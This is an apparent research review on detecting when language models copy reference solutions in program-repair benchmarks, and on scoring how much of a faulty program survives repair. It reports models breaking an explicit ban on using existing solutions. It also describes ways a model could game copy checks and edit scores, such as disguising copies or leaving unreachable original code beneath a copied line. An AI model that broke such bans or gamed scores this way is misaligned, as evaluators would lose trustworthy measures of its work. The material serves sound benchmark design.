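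Three fairly strong recent models sometimes broke an explicit ban on using an existing solution. GPT 5 mini's rate may be only 1% because it did so little, not because it followed the ban. In the main experiment, which had no internet access, it took an average of 15 steps per task, compared with 475 for Sonnet 4.6. These rates don't apply to repair prompts, because a model has to search the internet for source code but already has a reference that is in its prompt, and because the *ProgramBench* tasks are so hard that no model fully solved one.

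The rates are also uncertain, because the nine reviewers disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks for the three models with high rates. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program used, which five reviewers called a violation and four didn't. Yang and colleagues cut off internet access for the benchmark itself rather than rely on the ban or the reviewers.

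## Ways to detect a copied reference

Since some models copy even when told not to, a benchmark that puts the reference solution in the prompt has to check the outputs for copies. Any rule for detecting them can misclassify a real repair as a copy (a false rejection) or fail to flag a copied reference (a missed copy). Loosening the comparison, so that less exact matches count as copies, usually reduces missed copies but adds false rejections.

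### Identical text, tokens and trees

The strictest check is CodeApex's exact-match rule, and two outputs for `total` are enough to show both errors. Suppose the prompt contains reference B, and the model returns it with `xs` renamed to `a`:

```python
def total(a):
    return sum(a)
```

Changing each `xs` takes one substitution and one deletion, so this program is 4 edits from B and the rule accepts it. When reference A is in the prompt, the rule rejects the repair that deletes `1, ` from the loop but accepts the one that changes the 1 to a 0, although both show the same understanding of the fault.

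A slightly looser check ignores comments and spacing. Strickroth (2021), in *Plagiarism Detection Approaches for Simple Introductory Programming Assignments*, used a typical version on beginners' Java programs. It deletes comments, puts everything in lower case, and reduces each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to a single space. A copy with a blank line or a comment added no longer escapes, but one with a renamed variable does. (So does one that turns `cin>>aa` into `cin >> aa`, because this version shortens spaces without removing them all.)

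Python needs more care because indentation is part of the program. If a student's only mistake is to indent `return s` four spaces too far, putting it inside the loop, `total` returns after the first element. With all spacing removed, the faulty program and its correction are identical, so if the reference is the student's own correction, the obvious repair will always look like a copy.

A check can catch renamed variables by splitting each program into tokens (names, numbers, operators and keywords) and giving the variables standard names in order of appearance. The copy of B with `a` for `xs` then has the same tokens as B. *OverCode* (2015), a tool that helps teachers see how students' solutions vary, groups solutions whose code is identical after cleaning. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (Artser, Tigina and colleagues, 2024) describes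 Rhubarb, which goes further with 12 transformations, including renaming variables, deleting code that has no effect, writing `x += 1` as `x = x + 1`, and turning `x < y` into `y > x`.

Each transformation removes one kind of difference between a copy and the original but leaves others. For example, comparing renamed tokens would miss a copy of B that stores `sum(xs)` in a variable before returning it.

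Renaming also discards evidence that the model edited the student's program. Suppose the student had called the running sum `acc`, while reference A calls it `s`. A model that deletes `1, ` and keeps `acc` has clearly worked on the student's program, and the exact-match rule would accept the result. After renaming, the repair is identical to A and the check rejects it.

A further step is to compare syntax trees, as Orvalho and colleagues did with Granite's outputs and the lecturer's programs. Once variables are renamed, a test for identical trees adds little to a test for identical tokens beyond ignoring unnecessary brackets, as in `return (s)`. Trees are more useful for measuring how far apart two programs are, so that a check can reject anything within a set distance of the reference.

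The distance below which a repair counts as a copy is hard to choose. Rhubarb measures distance with GumTree, a program that counts the insertions, deletions and moves needed to turn one tree into another. In an example from Artser and colleagues, two solutions that differ only in two calls to Python's `list` function are 56 apart, because Rhubarb also counts the size of the code that an edit affects. A solution with a loop and a one-line solution to the same task are 530 apart. A limit low enough to avoid flagging most independent repairs could miss a copy without the `list` calls. A model can also evade a tree comparison by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or moving a few lines into a new function.

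### Shared passages

Comparing whole programs works badly when a model copies only part of the reference. Plagiarism detectors for programming courses look for shared passages instead. One of the best known is MOSS, short for Measure Of Software Similarity, which has been available to teachers since 1997. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, describe the algorithm behind it, using the line "A do run run run, a do run run" as their example:

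1. Remove whatever shouldn't affect the comparison. In ordinary text that means spaces, punctuation and capitals, which leaves `adorunrunrunadorunrun`. In programs, it can also mean replacing every variable name with the same letter.
2. Cut the result into overlapping pieces of k characters, called k-grams. With k = 5, the first three are `adoru`, `dorun` and `orunr`, and there are 17 in all.
3. Turn each k-gram into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same piece. The example uses made-up values. The first nine are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98 and 8, and the other eight are 88, 67, 39, 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98.
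4. Move a window of w numbers along the list, one place at a time. With w = 4, the first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, the second holds 74, 42, 17 and 98, and there are 14 windows.
5. Keep the smallest number in each window, or the rightmost if there is a tie. When several windows select the same number at the same position, record it once. This leaves five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

Two documents that share a fingerprint almost certainly share a passage. The method also guarantees that any shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters, here 8, produces a shared fingerprint. A passage of that length contains w consecutive k-grams, enough to fill a window. That window is the same in both documents, so the algorithm selects the same number from each.

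An older method, which keeps only the hashes divisible by some number p, offers no such guarantee. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages with p = 50, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had no fingerprint.

Winnowing saves space in large collections by keeping only about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes. A benchmark that compares each output with one reference can keep them all, which amounts to setting w to 1, but its designers still have to choose k. Schleimer and colleagues found informally that for each kind of document there is a value of k at which matches are probably copies, and that a slightly smaller value brings in many obvious false matches. They used a k of 50 in their web experiments. Reference B is only 26 characters long without spaces, so it would have no k-grams of that size.

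MOSS can also ignore matches with code that every student is expected to use, which teachers often hand out. A benchmark could treat the faulty program the same way, because a good repair keeps most of it. With spaces removed and k = 5, reference B has 22 k-grams, 10 of which don't occur in the faulty `total`. A copy of B contains all 10, and the repair that deletes `1, ` contains none. Even without a renaming step, the copy with `a` for `xs` contains 5 of them. But reference A adds only 4 k-grams to the faulty program, all at the point where `1, ` used to be, and the real repair contains all 4.

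JPlag, another widely used detector, doesn't use winnowing. As Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2000) explain in *JPlag*, it turns both programs into tokens and finds the longest run of tokens that they share. It marks that run as used, looks for the longest remaining one, and stops when no shared run has at least nine tokens. The similarity of programs P and Q is the share of their tokens that these runs cover:

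```
similarity = 2 × (tokens in shared runs) / (tokens in P + tokens in Q)
```

Moving whole functions around doesn't lower this number much, because the runs can come in any order. Breaking up the runs lowers it more, since a statement added in the middle of a nine-token run can hide that run. If the program has no more than 18 tokens, one such change can be enough.

JPlag is a poor fit for small repairs. Its default tokens for Java leave out expressions other than assignments and method calls, so they don't record whether a loop starts at 0 or 1. In a Java version of `total`, JPlag would rate the faulty program, its repair and reference A as 100% similar to one another. JPlag also skips very short programs. Artser and colleagues found that it ignored Python solutions with fewer than 12 tokens and could fully process only 46 of their 867 tasks. Reference B has only 11 words and symbols,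 and JPlag's tokens are coarser than individual words and symbols.

Copies are harder to identify among short programs, even when JPlag can read them. Prechelt and colleagues ran it on 60 student programs averaging 43 lines, in which they had marked six pairs as plagiarism, though they doubted that all six were really copies. A cutoff of 39% similarity caught all six pairs but also flagged 28 of the other 1,764. Raising the cutoff to 68% flagged none of the others but missed five of the six. For another exercise with longer programs, averaging 236 lines, any cutoff from 47% to 85% separated the two plagiarized pairs from the rest.

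### Comparing the output with both programs

An output's closeness to the reference is weak evidence of copying if the faulty program was already close to the reference. A two-sided check therefore measures the output's distance from both the faulty program and the reference, and treats the output as a copy if it is nearer to the reference. The distance can be measured in characters, tokens or syntax-tree nodes.

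When distance is measured in character edits, the check catches the copy of B that replaces `xs` with `a`, because it is 4 edits from B and at least 57 from the faulty program. If the prompt contains B and the model repairs the loop by deleting `1, `, the check accepts the output, which is 3 edits from the faulty program and at least 52 from B. If the prompt contains A, the check still wrongly rejects that repair, because it is 0 edits from A and 3 from the faulty program. The check accepts the repair that changes the 1 to a 0, which is 1 edit from the faulty program and 3 from A.

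The triangle inequality shows when the check is reliable. Let D be the edit distance between the faulty program and the reference. An output fewer than D/2 edits from one of them must be more than D/2 edits from the other. The check therefore catches every copy that the model has disguised with fewer than D/2 edits, and accepts every repair that takes fewer than D/2 edits. For reference B, D is at least 55, so the check catches any copy disguised with up to 27 edits. For reference A, D is 3, so the guarantee covers only outputs a single edit away from one of the programs.

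*Repairing Bugs in Python Assignments Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Cambronero and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples with real student programs. Its system, MMAPR, used OpenAI's Codex model to repair 286 programs from an introductory course at an Indian university. In one example, the program had to read two numbers and print a result that depended on which were prime. MMAPR's repair was 95 edits from the student's program, while the instructor's solution was 188 edits away. In the other, a palindrome checker, the distances were 52 and 97. The paper presumably counts these edits in tokens, as it does in its main results.

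Zhang and colleagues use the numbers to show that the repairs were closer to the students' programs than the instructor's solutions were. A two-sided check also needs the distance from the repair to the instructor's solution, which they don't give. Based on the known distances, it could be as low as 93 in the first example (188 − 95) and 45 in the second (97 − 52). In both cases, that would put the repair nearer to the instructor's solution than to the student's program.

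For the palindrome program, at least, the true distance must be much larger than 45, because the instructor's solution is a single line, while the repair keeps the student's overall structure and adds lines. Neither repair could be a copy of the instructor's solution, since MMAPR doesn't put that solution in the prompt. The first repair is large partly because Codex also moved the student's repeated test for prime numbers into a function. A real repair can therefore be about half as far from the faulty program as the reference is, which is the point where the guarantee stops holding.

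MMAPR can add up to three pairs of other students' faulty and corrected programs to the prompt. With these examples, it repaired 96.5% of the programs, up from 86.7%, and the average distance between the repair and the student's program stayed at about 31 tokens. That average is evidence against widespread copying, as is MMAPR's selection rule, which picks the passing candidate closest to the student's program.

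On one of the harder assignments, though, the number of repairs rose from 14 to 21 out of 23, and the average distance rose from 91 to 107. If the first 14 repairs didn't change, the seven new ones averaged about 138 edits. They may have been difficult repairs or copies of another student's program. Zhang and colleagues report no copy check, but a two-sided comparison with the programs in the prompt could help distinguish copies from difficult repairs.

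A two-sided check also accepts some outputs that aren't repairs. For example, it accepts a regenerated program that is 120 edits from the faulty program and 130 from the reference, because the program is nearer to the faulty one. The check therefore also needs an edit limit or something similar. No comparison of programs can distinguish a copy of the reference from a repair that is identical to it, so a benchmark can only measure how often such repairs occur.

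### How often independent solutions coincide

University courses provide some evidence, because hundreds of students write programs for the same exercise. Strickroth compared every pair of solutions to two Java exercises. One, a calculation about paying in installments, took about 25 lines. The other took about 20 and used `if` and `else` to choose between three cases. Tutors had confirmed 63 plagiarized pairs in the first exercise, and Strickroth knew of none in the second. The table gives the number of pairs that each method rated at least 80% similar.

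| Method | Installment calculation (about 21,500 pairs) | Three cases (189,420 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, original text | 8 | 31,355 |
| Edit distance, comments and spacing normalized | 43 | 79,165 |
| Plaggie (shared runs, like JPlag) | 90 | 52,209 |
| SIM (tokens) | 31 | 290 |
| Sherlock (winnowing) | 4 | 1,051 |

Normalized edit distance put 42% of all pairs on the second exercise at 80% similarity or higher, compared with 0.2% (43 pairs) on the first. Of those 43 pairs, 36 were known plagiarism. The two exercises are almost equally long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Students have few decisions to make when a program only has to choose between three cases.

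*Variability-Inducing Requirements for Programs* (Pang and Vahid, 2023) found the same problem in a C++ course at the University of California, Riverside. The study looked at five early exercises. One was to print the largest of three numbers, the task that Granite and CodeGemma answered with the lecturer's program. In a class of 329 students, an average of 687 pairs of programs per exercise scored at least 9 out of 10 on a similarity detector based on MOSS. Some of those students may have copied, but the instructors usually couldn't tell from the programs.

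The researchers then added a small requirement to each exercise that students could meet in several ways. In the exercise about three numbers, students also had to print how many times the largest number appeared. Some counted at the end, and others while looking for the largest. The average fell to 135 pairs, even though the next class, with 539 students, had far more possible pairs. As a share of possible pairs, it fell from about 1.3% to 0.09%. Average scores barely changed (98% and 96%), but students spent 31 minutes on each exercise instead of 18. The later class also had a more lenient policy on late work, which may have reduced copying a little.

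Benchmark designers could use the same method, choosing or adapting exercises so that independent solutions vary. But they can't take the rate of innocent matches from these courses, because Strickroth counted similar pairs, as did Pang and Vahid, while a copy check compares every output with one particular program. Suppose 60% of students write the same solution and everyone else writes something unique. Two random students then match 36% of the time, but if the reference is the common solution, 60% of students match it. Lecturers' solutions to simple exercises may well be the common ones.

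In program repair, the model starts from a student's program, which also affects how often its output matches the reference without copying. Such matches should be more frequent than in these courses if the reference is a corrected version of that program, and rarer if someone else wrote the reference.

### Measuring the rate of innocent matches

A benchmark can measure its own rate of innocent matches by running the same model on the same items with the reference removed from the prompt. Some outputs will still match the reference, but the model can't have copied those from the prompt.

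Suppose that 8 outputs in 100 match without the reference and 30 in 100 match with it. Let m₀ and m₁ be these two rates, and let c be the share of outputs that the model copied when it saw the reference. If the remaining outputs match at the innocent rate, then

```
m₁ = c + (1 − c) × m₀
c  = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀) = (0.30 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.24
```

The model therefore copied in about 24 of the 30 matches and produced the other 6 or so without copying. A rule that rejected all 30 would be wrong about one time in five.

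This estimate assumes that the model copies equally often on all items. If it copies only on items where it wouldn't have matched the reference otherwise, 22 of the 30 matches are copies. If it also copies on every item where it would have matched anyway, all 30 are copies. With 100 items, the difference of 22 percentage points also has a margin of error of about 10 points. With the same rates and CodeApex's 1,330 items, the margin would be about 3 points.

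Granite's results with program sketches allow a rough calibration of this kind. Its distance scores imply that at most about 150 of its 681 repairs matched the reference when the prompt did not include it, compared with 442 repairs when the prompt did. Including the reference therefore added at least about 290 matches. Fu and colleagues could have counted matches exactly for CodeApex without rerunning any model, because two of their three prompts had no standard code.

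The run without a reference probably underestimates how often repairs match the reference without copying. A correct program in the prompt may help the model find the fault, so it makes more real repairs and some of them match. The program may also influence the model's style. After reading reference A, a model may be more likely to delete the starting value of `range` than to change it to 0.

One way to allow for this is to put a different correct program in the prompt and count matches with the original reference. If 12 outputs in 100 matched, the estimate of copying would fall from 24 to about 20.

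Because these totals don't identify which outputs are copies, the benchmark can also run each item many times without the reference. If the output matches the reference in 15 of 20 such runs, a match when the reference is shown is weak evidence of copying, but it is good evidence if none of the 20 match. Reference B might be less distinctive than it looks, because a model that regenerates `total` without reading the loop could easily write `return sum(xs)` unaided.

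The same runs can set the cutoff for a check that reports similarity as a percentage. If only 5 of 500 outputs written without the reference exceed a certain similarity, rejecting everything above it should wrongly reject about 1% of outputs, though the reference's influence on style could again affect this rate. Each tool needs its own cutoff because tools score the same code differently. For the 63 plagiarized pairs in Strickroth's first exercise, the average similarity was 94% with JPlag, 62% with MOSS and 22% with Sherlock.

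Measuring how many copies a check misses requires a separate test, with outputs that are known to be copies. Prechelt and colleagues obtained some by posting students' programs online and asking volunteers to disguise them without spending much time on it. They received 25 disguised versions of programs for a short exercise and 40 for a longer one. For the short exercise, JPlag could detect 70 to 80% of the copied pairs without flagging any innocent ones. For the longer exercise, a single well-disguised program prevented a perfect result. A benchmark could test its own check by disguising its reference solutions in the same ways, such as by renaming variables, reordering statements and rewriting loops, and counting how many the check misses.

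## Scoring how much of the faulty program survives

A benchmark can compare the model's output with the faulty program instead of the reference solution, and give higher scores to outputs that keep the correct parts. CodeApex's edit limit is a crude version of this, because all outputs within the limit count the same and all outputs beyond it score zero. Later studies use graded scores.

These studies measure regeneration, and none of them shows the model a reference solution for the program it has to fix. Copying a reference that is unlike the faulty program also discards the work of the faulty program's author, so a score that is low for regenerated programs should also be low for such copies. A copy of a reference that closely resembles the faulty program could still score high.

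### Counting the surviving lines

The simplest graded score is the consistency rate, which Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, define as the number of lines that the output keeps from the faulty program, divided by the number of lines in the output. If the faulty program has n lines, the model deletes or changes a of them, and b lines of the output are new or changed, then

```
consistency = (n − a) / (n − a + b)
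```

Reference A changes one of five lines in `total`, so its rate is 4/5. Reference B has two lines, and only the first, `def total(xs):`, comes from `total`, so its rate is 1/2.

That is generous to B, which discards four of the author's five lines. Deleted lines don't appear in the denominator, so a short output can score well after throwing most of the program away. Stoica and colleagues therefore use the Jaccard similarity, which does count them:

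```
similarity = kept / (kept + deleted + added)
```

A changed line counts once as deleted and once as added. Reference A keeps four lines, deletes one and adds one, which gives a score of 4/6. Reference B keeps one line, deletes four and adds one, which gives 1/6.

Some faults need bigger changes than others, so Stoica and colleagues also compare the model with the user who wrote the program. Their similarity ratio divides the model output's similarity to the faulty program by that of the user's fix. A ratio above 1 means the model kept more of the faulty program than the user did. If A is the user's fix of `total`, a model that returns B has a ratio of (1/6) / (4/6), or 0.25.

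All of these scores ignore the tests, so a model can do very well by returning the faulty program unchanged. For `total`, that would give a consistency rate of 1 and a similarity ratio of 1.5. Dai and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a small open model, often did this, so they set the consistency rate of unchanged programs to 0. A model can still avoid the 0 by making a pointless edit, so the consistency rate means little without the pass rate. When the prompt simply asked for a correction, CodeLlama's consistency rate averaged 55%, twice GPT-4o's 27%, but it repaired 11% of the 1,668 test programs, while GPT-4o repaired 63%.

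GPT-4o's 63% excludes some programs that worked, because Dai and colleagues gave no credit when GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a correct program instead of doing the task. Three experienced evaluators settled the final results. Unlike a fixed edit limit, people can allow for a rewrite that the program needed, but other researchers would find their decisions hard to reproduce.

Marking the suspect lines improved both the repair rate and the consistency rate. Dai and colleagues trained CodeLlama to put a minus sign in front of those lines and gave the marked programs to GPT-4o, which repaired 68% of them with a consistency rate of 49%.

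The rate can also serve as a filter. In their 2026 work on tutoring, Dai and colleagues used it to select pairs of faulty and corrected submissions similar enough to serve as examples of a repair.

### Repairing compared with starting over

After filtering their Codeforces submissions, Stoica and colleagues had 567 pairs. They used 30% of the problems to develop a prompt and tested the models on the remaining 356 pairs. They checked the outputs with Codeforces's public tests and extra tests written by the model DeepSeek-R1.

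They tried three prompts. The plain repair prompt includes a warning that the model loses points for every extra line it changes, and the scratch prompt contains only the problem. They made the third by running the plain repair prompt through GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts to raise a chosen score. Here, an output that passed the tests scored its similarity ratio, capped at 1, and any other output scored 0.

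Each cell below gives the average similarity ratio, followed by the share of problems solved.

| Similarity of the user's own fix | Prompt | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% (60 pairs) | Plain repair | 0.59, 80% | 0.90, 77% | 1.02, 83% |
| | Optimized repair | 0.70, 73% | 0.94, 72% | 1.20, 77% |
| | Scratch | 0.14, 87% | 0.13, 87% | 0.15, 97% |
| 70–80% (66 pairs) | Plain repair | 0.51, 83% | 0.68, 85% | 0.94, 91% |
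| | Optimized repair | 0.48, 82% | 0.72, 82% | 0.96, 91% |
| | Scratch | 0.11, 89% | 0.11, 91% | 0.12, 97% |
| 80–90% (115 pairs) | Plain repair | 0.65, 74% | 0.79, 78% | 0.87, 86% |
| | Optimized repair | 0.61, 75% | 0.84, 72% | 0.94, 77% |
| | Scratch | 0.10, 92% | 0.10, 92% | 0.11, 98% |
| 90–100% (115 pairs) | Plain repair | 0.64, 73% | 0.72, 89% | 0.83, 95% |
| | Optimized repair | 0.61, 75% | 0.76, 83% | 0.93, 90% |
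| | Scratch | 0.09, 90% | 0.09, 90% | 0.10, 93% |

All three models usually solved more problems from scratch than by repair, and the two smaller ones did so even on the smallest fixes. Over all 356 pairs, GPT-5.1 solved about 96% from scratch, 89% with the plain repair prompt and 84% with the optimized one. GPT-5-nano solved about 90%, 76% and 76%.

With the optimized prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept more of the user's program in every range but generally solved fewer problems. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the prompt's many rules about small edits distracted the models from fixing the fault. GPT-5-nano kept less of the program in three of the four ranges, even though GEPA had tuned the prompt on that model.

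With the optimized prompt and its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 had a similarity ratio of 0.96 to the users' programs in the 80–90% range, slightly above the 0.94 it reached with reasoning. However, it solved only 41% of the problems.

Both repair prompts require small edits, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from that requirement and how much from working with someone else's program. A third prompt allowing repairs of any size would have separated the two effects.

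Asking for small edits doesn't always reduce the number of successful repairs. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. The functions they tested average about ten lines, and 92% of the faults can be fixed by changing at most two tokens, so the request also gives the model a hint about the fault. But a contest submission may need a third of its lines replaced, and the same request can then rule out a correct repair. That would explain why GPT-5.1 repaired best where the users' own fixes were smallest. It doesn't explain why GPT-5-nano solved 73% of those same items by repair and 90% from scratch.

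Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. They rewarded it for passing the tests and subtracted a penalty for excess editing, so a passing program with very large edits received a lower reward than a failing one. On types of fault absent from its training, the model passed 78.2% of items, compared with 73.5% for a version rewarded only for correctness. Its excess editing was about a quarter as large (0.050 against 0.189). At least for faults with a small fix, a model can learn to keep more of a program without repairing fewer faults.

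### Testing whether each edit was needed

Counting changed lines measures how much the model edited, but not whether those lines needed editing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* can check whether they did because it inserts the faults itself.

The researchers start from correct solutions in two existing collections of Python tasks. They give a language model a solution, a type of defect and a choice of lines, and it has to add, delete or change exactly one line. They keep the result only if it fails the tests. They then combine up to four such faults in one program, at least three lines apart, so that fixing one shouldn't affect the others. This produced 7,589 items, and 5,751 remained after the researchers removed those that at least seven of the nine tested models repaired perfectly.

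Suppose a program has k faults and the model edits m lines. For each fault i, the software builds a hybrid program Cᵢ, in which the model's edits deal with fault i and the known correct edits deal with all the others. If Cᵢ passes the tests, so that F(Cᵢ) = 1, the model has fixed that fault. With eᵢ for the number of lines that fault i should take to fix, the two scores are

```
bug recall     = (1/k) × Σ F(Cᵢ)
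edit precision = (1/m) × Σ F(Cᵢ) × eᵢ
```

Bug recall is the share of faults that the model fixed, and edit precision is the share of its edits that were needed. If a program has two one-line faults and a model edits six lines but fixes only one fault, its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/6. The model would score zero on tests alone, because the other fault still makes the program fail.

A good repair sometimes takes more lines than the researchers expected, so the precision they report includes a tolerance. The software looks for the shortest run of the model's edited lines that still fixes the fault. It credits that many lines, up to the expected number plus two. Suppose a model leaves the loop in `total` alone and replaces `s = 0` with these lines:

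```python
    if not xs:
        return 0
    s = xs[0]
```

The expected repair edits one line and this repair edits three, but all three edits are necessary if the tests include an empty list. The precision is therefore 1 with the tolerance and 1/3 without it. A model that corrects the loop and also adds the same check for an empty list gets 1/3 even with the tolerance, because the corrected loop already handles empty lists.

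### Passing without precision

For the main results, the researchers prompted the model to make minimal edits and not to write a new solution. They later built a second set of 484 items with larger faults. Some faults span two to four lines of a longer program, and others up to 30 lines in files from real software projects. The tolerance for this set is one line.

| Model | Faults | Edit precision | Bug recall | Passed all tests |
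|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One line | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One line | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | One line | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | One line | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | One line | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Larger | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Larger | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
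| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Larger | 68.7% | 77.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Larger | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Larger | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

On one-line faults, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same share of items, but about 60% of GPT-5.1-Codex's edits were unnecessary, compared with 28% of Claude's. On all 7,589 items, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was 50.3% and Claude's was 78.1%. Removing the easy items lowered every model's scores.

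Newer models are more precise, though the gap between companies remains. On the larger faults, GPT-5.5 was 24 percentage points more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex but 17 points less precise than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and colleagues found the same order using a different measure and different programs, with GPT-5.5 doing about four times as much excess editing as Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate in the second set and tied for the highest precision, so a model doesn't have to rewrite programs to pass.

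On a sample of 500 items, the researchers let models revise their answers up to three times. In one version, the models also saw the tests and error messages. More programs passed, but the models did not edit less, and precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached a precision of only about 50%.

GPT-5.1-Codex's recall on one-line faults is lower than its pass rate, even though a program that passes every test should have no detectable faults left. This can happen when the model restructures the code. Its edits for one fault may not work in the hybrid program, where the software inserts them into the original structure, and the fault then counts as unfixed. The researchers examined passing programs with imperfect recall and found that 70% were correct, but the software couldn't match them up because the model had rewritten the code. Bug recall therefore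 partly measures how much of the faulty program survived.

Low precision rarely means that the model rewrote the whole program. Among the examined passing programs that fixed every fault but made unneeded edits, about 67% changed correct code alongside the repair, and only 8% were complete rewrites. Copying a reference solution very different from the faulty program would also look like a complete rewrite.

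It is unclear how well the injected faults represent real ones. Experts who saw 100 of them mixed with 100 faults from another benchmark, DebugBench, were asked which had occurred naturally and were right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. But as Stoica and colleagues note, language models implanted the DebugBench faults in correct submissions. The comparison therefore shows only that two sets of artificial faults look alike.

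### What a copied reference would score

These studies never put a reference in the prompt, so the effect of copying on their scores has to be calculated. The table shows those scores for five outputs for `total`, all of which pass the tests. It treats A as both the author's own fix and the correct program into which someone introduced the fault, and it uses a tolerance of two lines.

| Output | Consistency rate | Jaccard similarity | Similarity ratio | Edit precision |
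|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loop rewritten as `for x in xs`, adding `x` each time | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Loop corrected and `s` renamed `acc` | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reference B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| `return sum(xs)` inserted above `s = 0`, the rest unchanged | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

A copy of B scores poorly on everything except the consistency rate. Longer programs should give a clearer result, because a two-line function shares its first line with almost any other solution. Outputs from the scratch prompt roughly indicate how a copy of a distant reference would score, since the model also wrote them without regard to the user's program. Their average similarity ratios were between 0.09 and 0.15, mostly because contest programs tend to begin with the same few lines. The repairs averaged between 0.48 and 1.20. Individual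 outputs will vary more than these averages, but a benchmark could probably tell most copies of a distant reference from most repairs.

Disguising such a copy with small edits doesn't raise its score. Renaming `xs` to `a` in B evades the exact-match rule, but it also changes the only line that B shares with the author's program, so the consistency rate falls from 0.50 to 0. To raise the score, the model would have to restore lines from the faulty program.

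These measures compare the output only with the faulty program, so a copy of A gets the best score that any sensible repair could get. By contrast, the distance score that Orvalho and colleagues used is 0 for any copy of the reference.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* and Zhu and colleagues both make their faulty programs by damaging a correct one. If the prompt included that correct program, a model could copy it and get perfect scores, with edit precision and bug recall of 1 and excess editing of 0, whether or not it could debug. A reference added to the prompt would therefore have to be a different solution to the same problem, rather than the original program, the most obvious choice.

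The last row of the table shows how an output can copy a distant reference and still score high. The output takes its one working line from B and leaves the author's whole program underneath, where Python never runs it. All five original lines survive, so three of the scores are higher than for the real repair, and the edit precision is also 1 if the software pairs the inserted line with the fault. There is no sign that models do this, but a model trained to raise one of these scores while shown a reference might learn to. A benchmark could prevent this by deleting unreachable code before scoring.

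The scores also can't show whether a model copied a solution such as `return sum(xs)` from the prompt or wrote it unaided. This is fair if the purpose is to reward repair, since neither copying nor writing a new solution repairs the author's program. To measure how often models copy, a researcher still has to compare their outputs with the reference solution or run them again without it in the prompt.

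### Real repairs that lose marks

The third row of the table shows a real repair. The model corrected the loop and also gave the running sum a clearer name, which changed every line that mentions it. The repair's consistency rate is 0.20, well below the 0.50 for a copy of B, and its edit precision is the same as the copy's. The renaming was unnecessary, but a student would still recognize the program as their own.

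Counting tokens instead of lines largely solves this. In Zhu and colleagues' measure, renaming `s` changes three of the 24 tokens in the faulty function's body, so the excess over reference A is 3/24, or about 0.13. For a copy of B, the excess is 19/24, or about 0.79.

Human judgments mostly agree with the measure of excess editing. Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. Where a majority agreed, the repair they judged more faithful to the original had less excess editing in 97% of cases, and the repair they judged easier to review had less in 95%. Edit precision also correlates fairly well (0.72) with programmers' ratings of how targeted each repair was.

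Even so, large edits aren't always unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues had someone examine 100 passing repairs with high excess editing. Of the 96 clear cases, 17 (about 18%) were valid alternative fixes, so a benchmark that voided every repair above a similar cutoff would be wrong about that often. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* has a smaller problem of the same kind. In about 2% of the passing programs with full recall and imperfect precision, the model lost marks for fixing a genuine fault already in the original solution.

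Those rates come from programs in which a small fix always exists, because the researchers had damaged a correct program in one or a few places. Programs that people write can take the wrong approach from the start. Stoica and colleagues kept 567 submissions and discarded about 900 that were less than 60% similar to the user's eventual solution. Dai and colleagues applied a similar filter. Many users whose submissions were discarded had presumably given up on their first approach and started again, and a model that did the same would have scored badly on every measure here. A benchmark that uses students' programs without such a filter needs something like the similarity ratio, which lowers the standard when the student's own correction was also a rewrite.

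## Test designs in which copying earns no credit

Copy checks and edit scores deal with copying after the model has produced its output. A benchmark can also make copying pointless from the start by leaving complete programs out of the prompt, or by asking for something that the reference solution doesn't contain, such as the number of the faulty line.

### Help in words

*CREF* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) withholds the corrected code and gives models help in words. Its benchmark, TutorCode, has 1,239 faulty C++ programs that 427 students wrote for 35 problems on a company's teaching platform. Every prompt contains the problem and the faulty program, which the model has to repair. Prompts can also include a tutor's guidance, a description of a solution, the tests that the program failed, or some combination of these.

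A tutor writes the guidance after reading the student's program, in 38 words on average. The guidance leaves out the corrected code but can nearly give away the repair. In one printed example, the tutor tells the student to advance the counter `i` on line 30 and adds a reminder to clear an array between inputs. The solution description covers the problem in general, without regard to the student's program. For `total`, the guidance might be "check which element the loop starts with", and the description might be "add up all the elements and return the result".

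The table shows the share of programs repaired, averaged over five tries. The number in brackets is the size of the successful repairs relative to the student's own correction, measured in tree edits. A value of 2 means the model changed twice as much as the student did.

| Help in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude Instant | Bard | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
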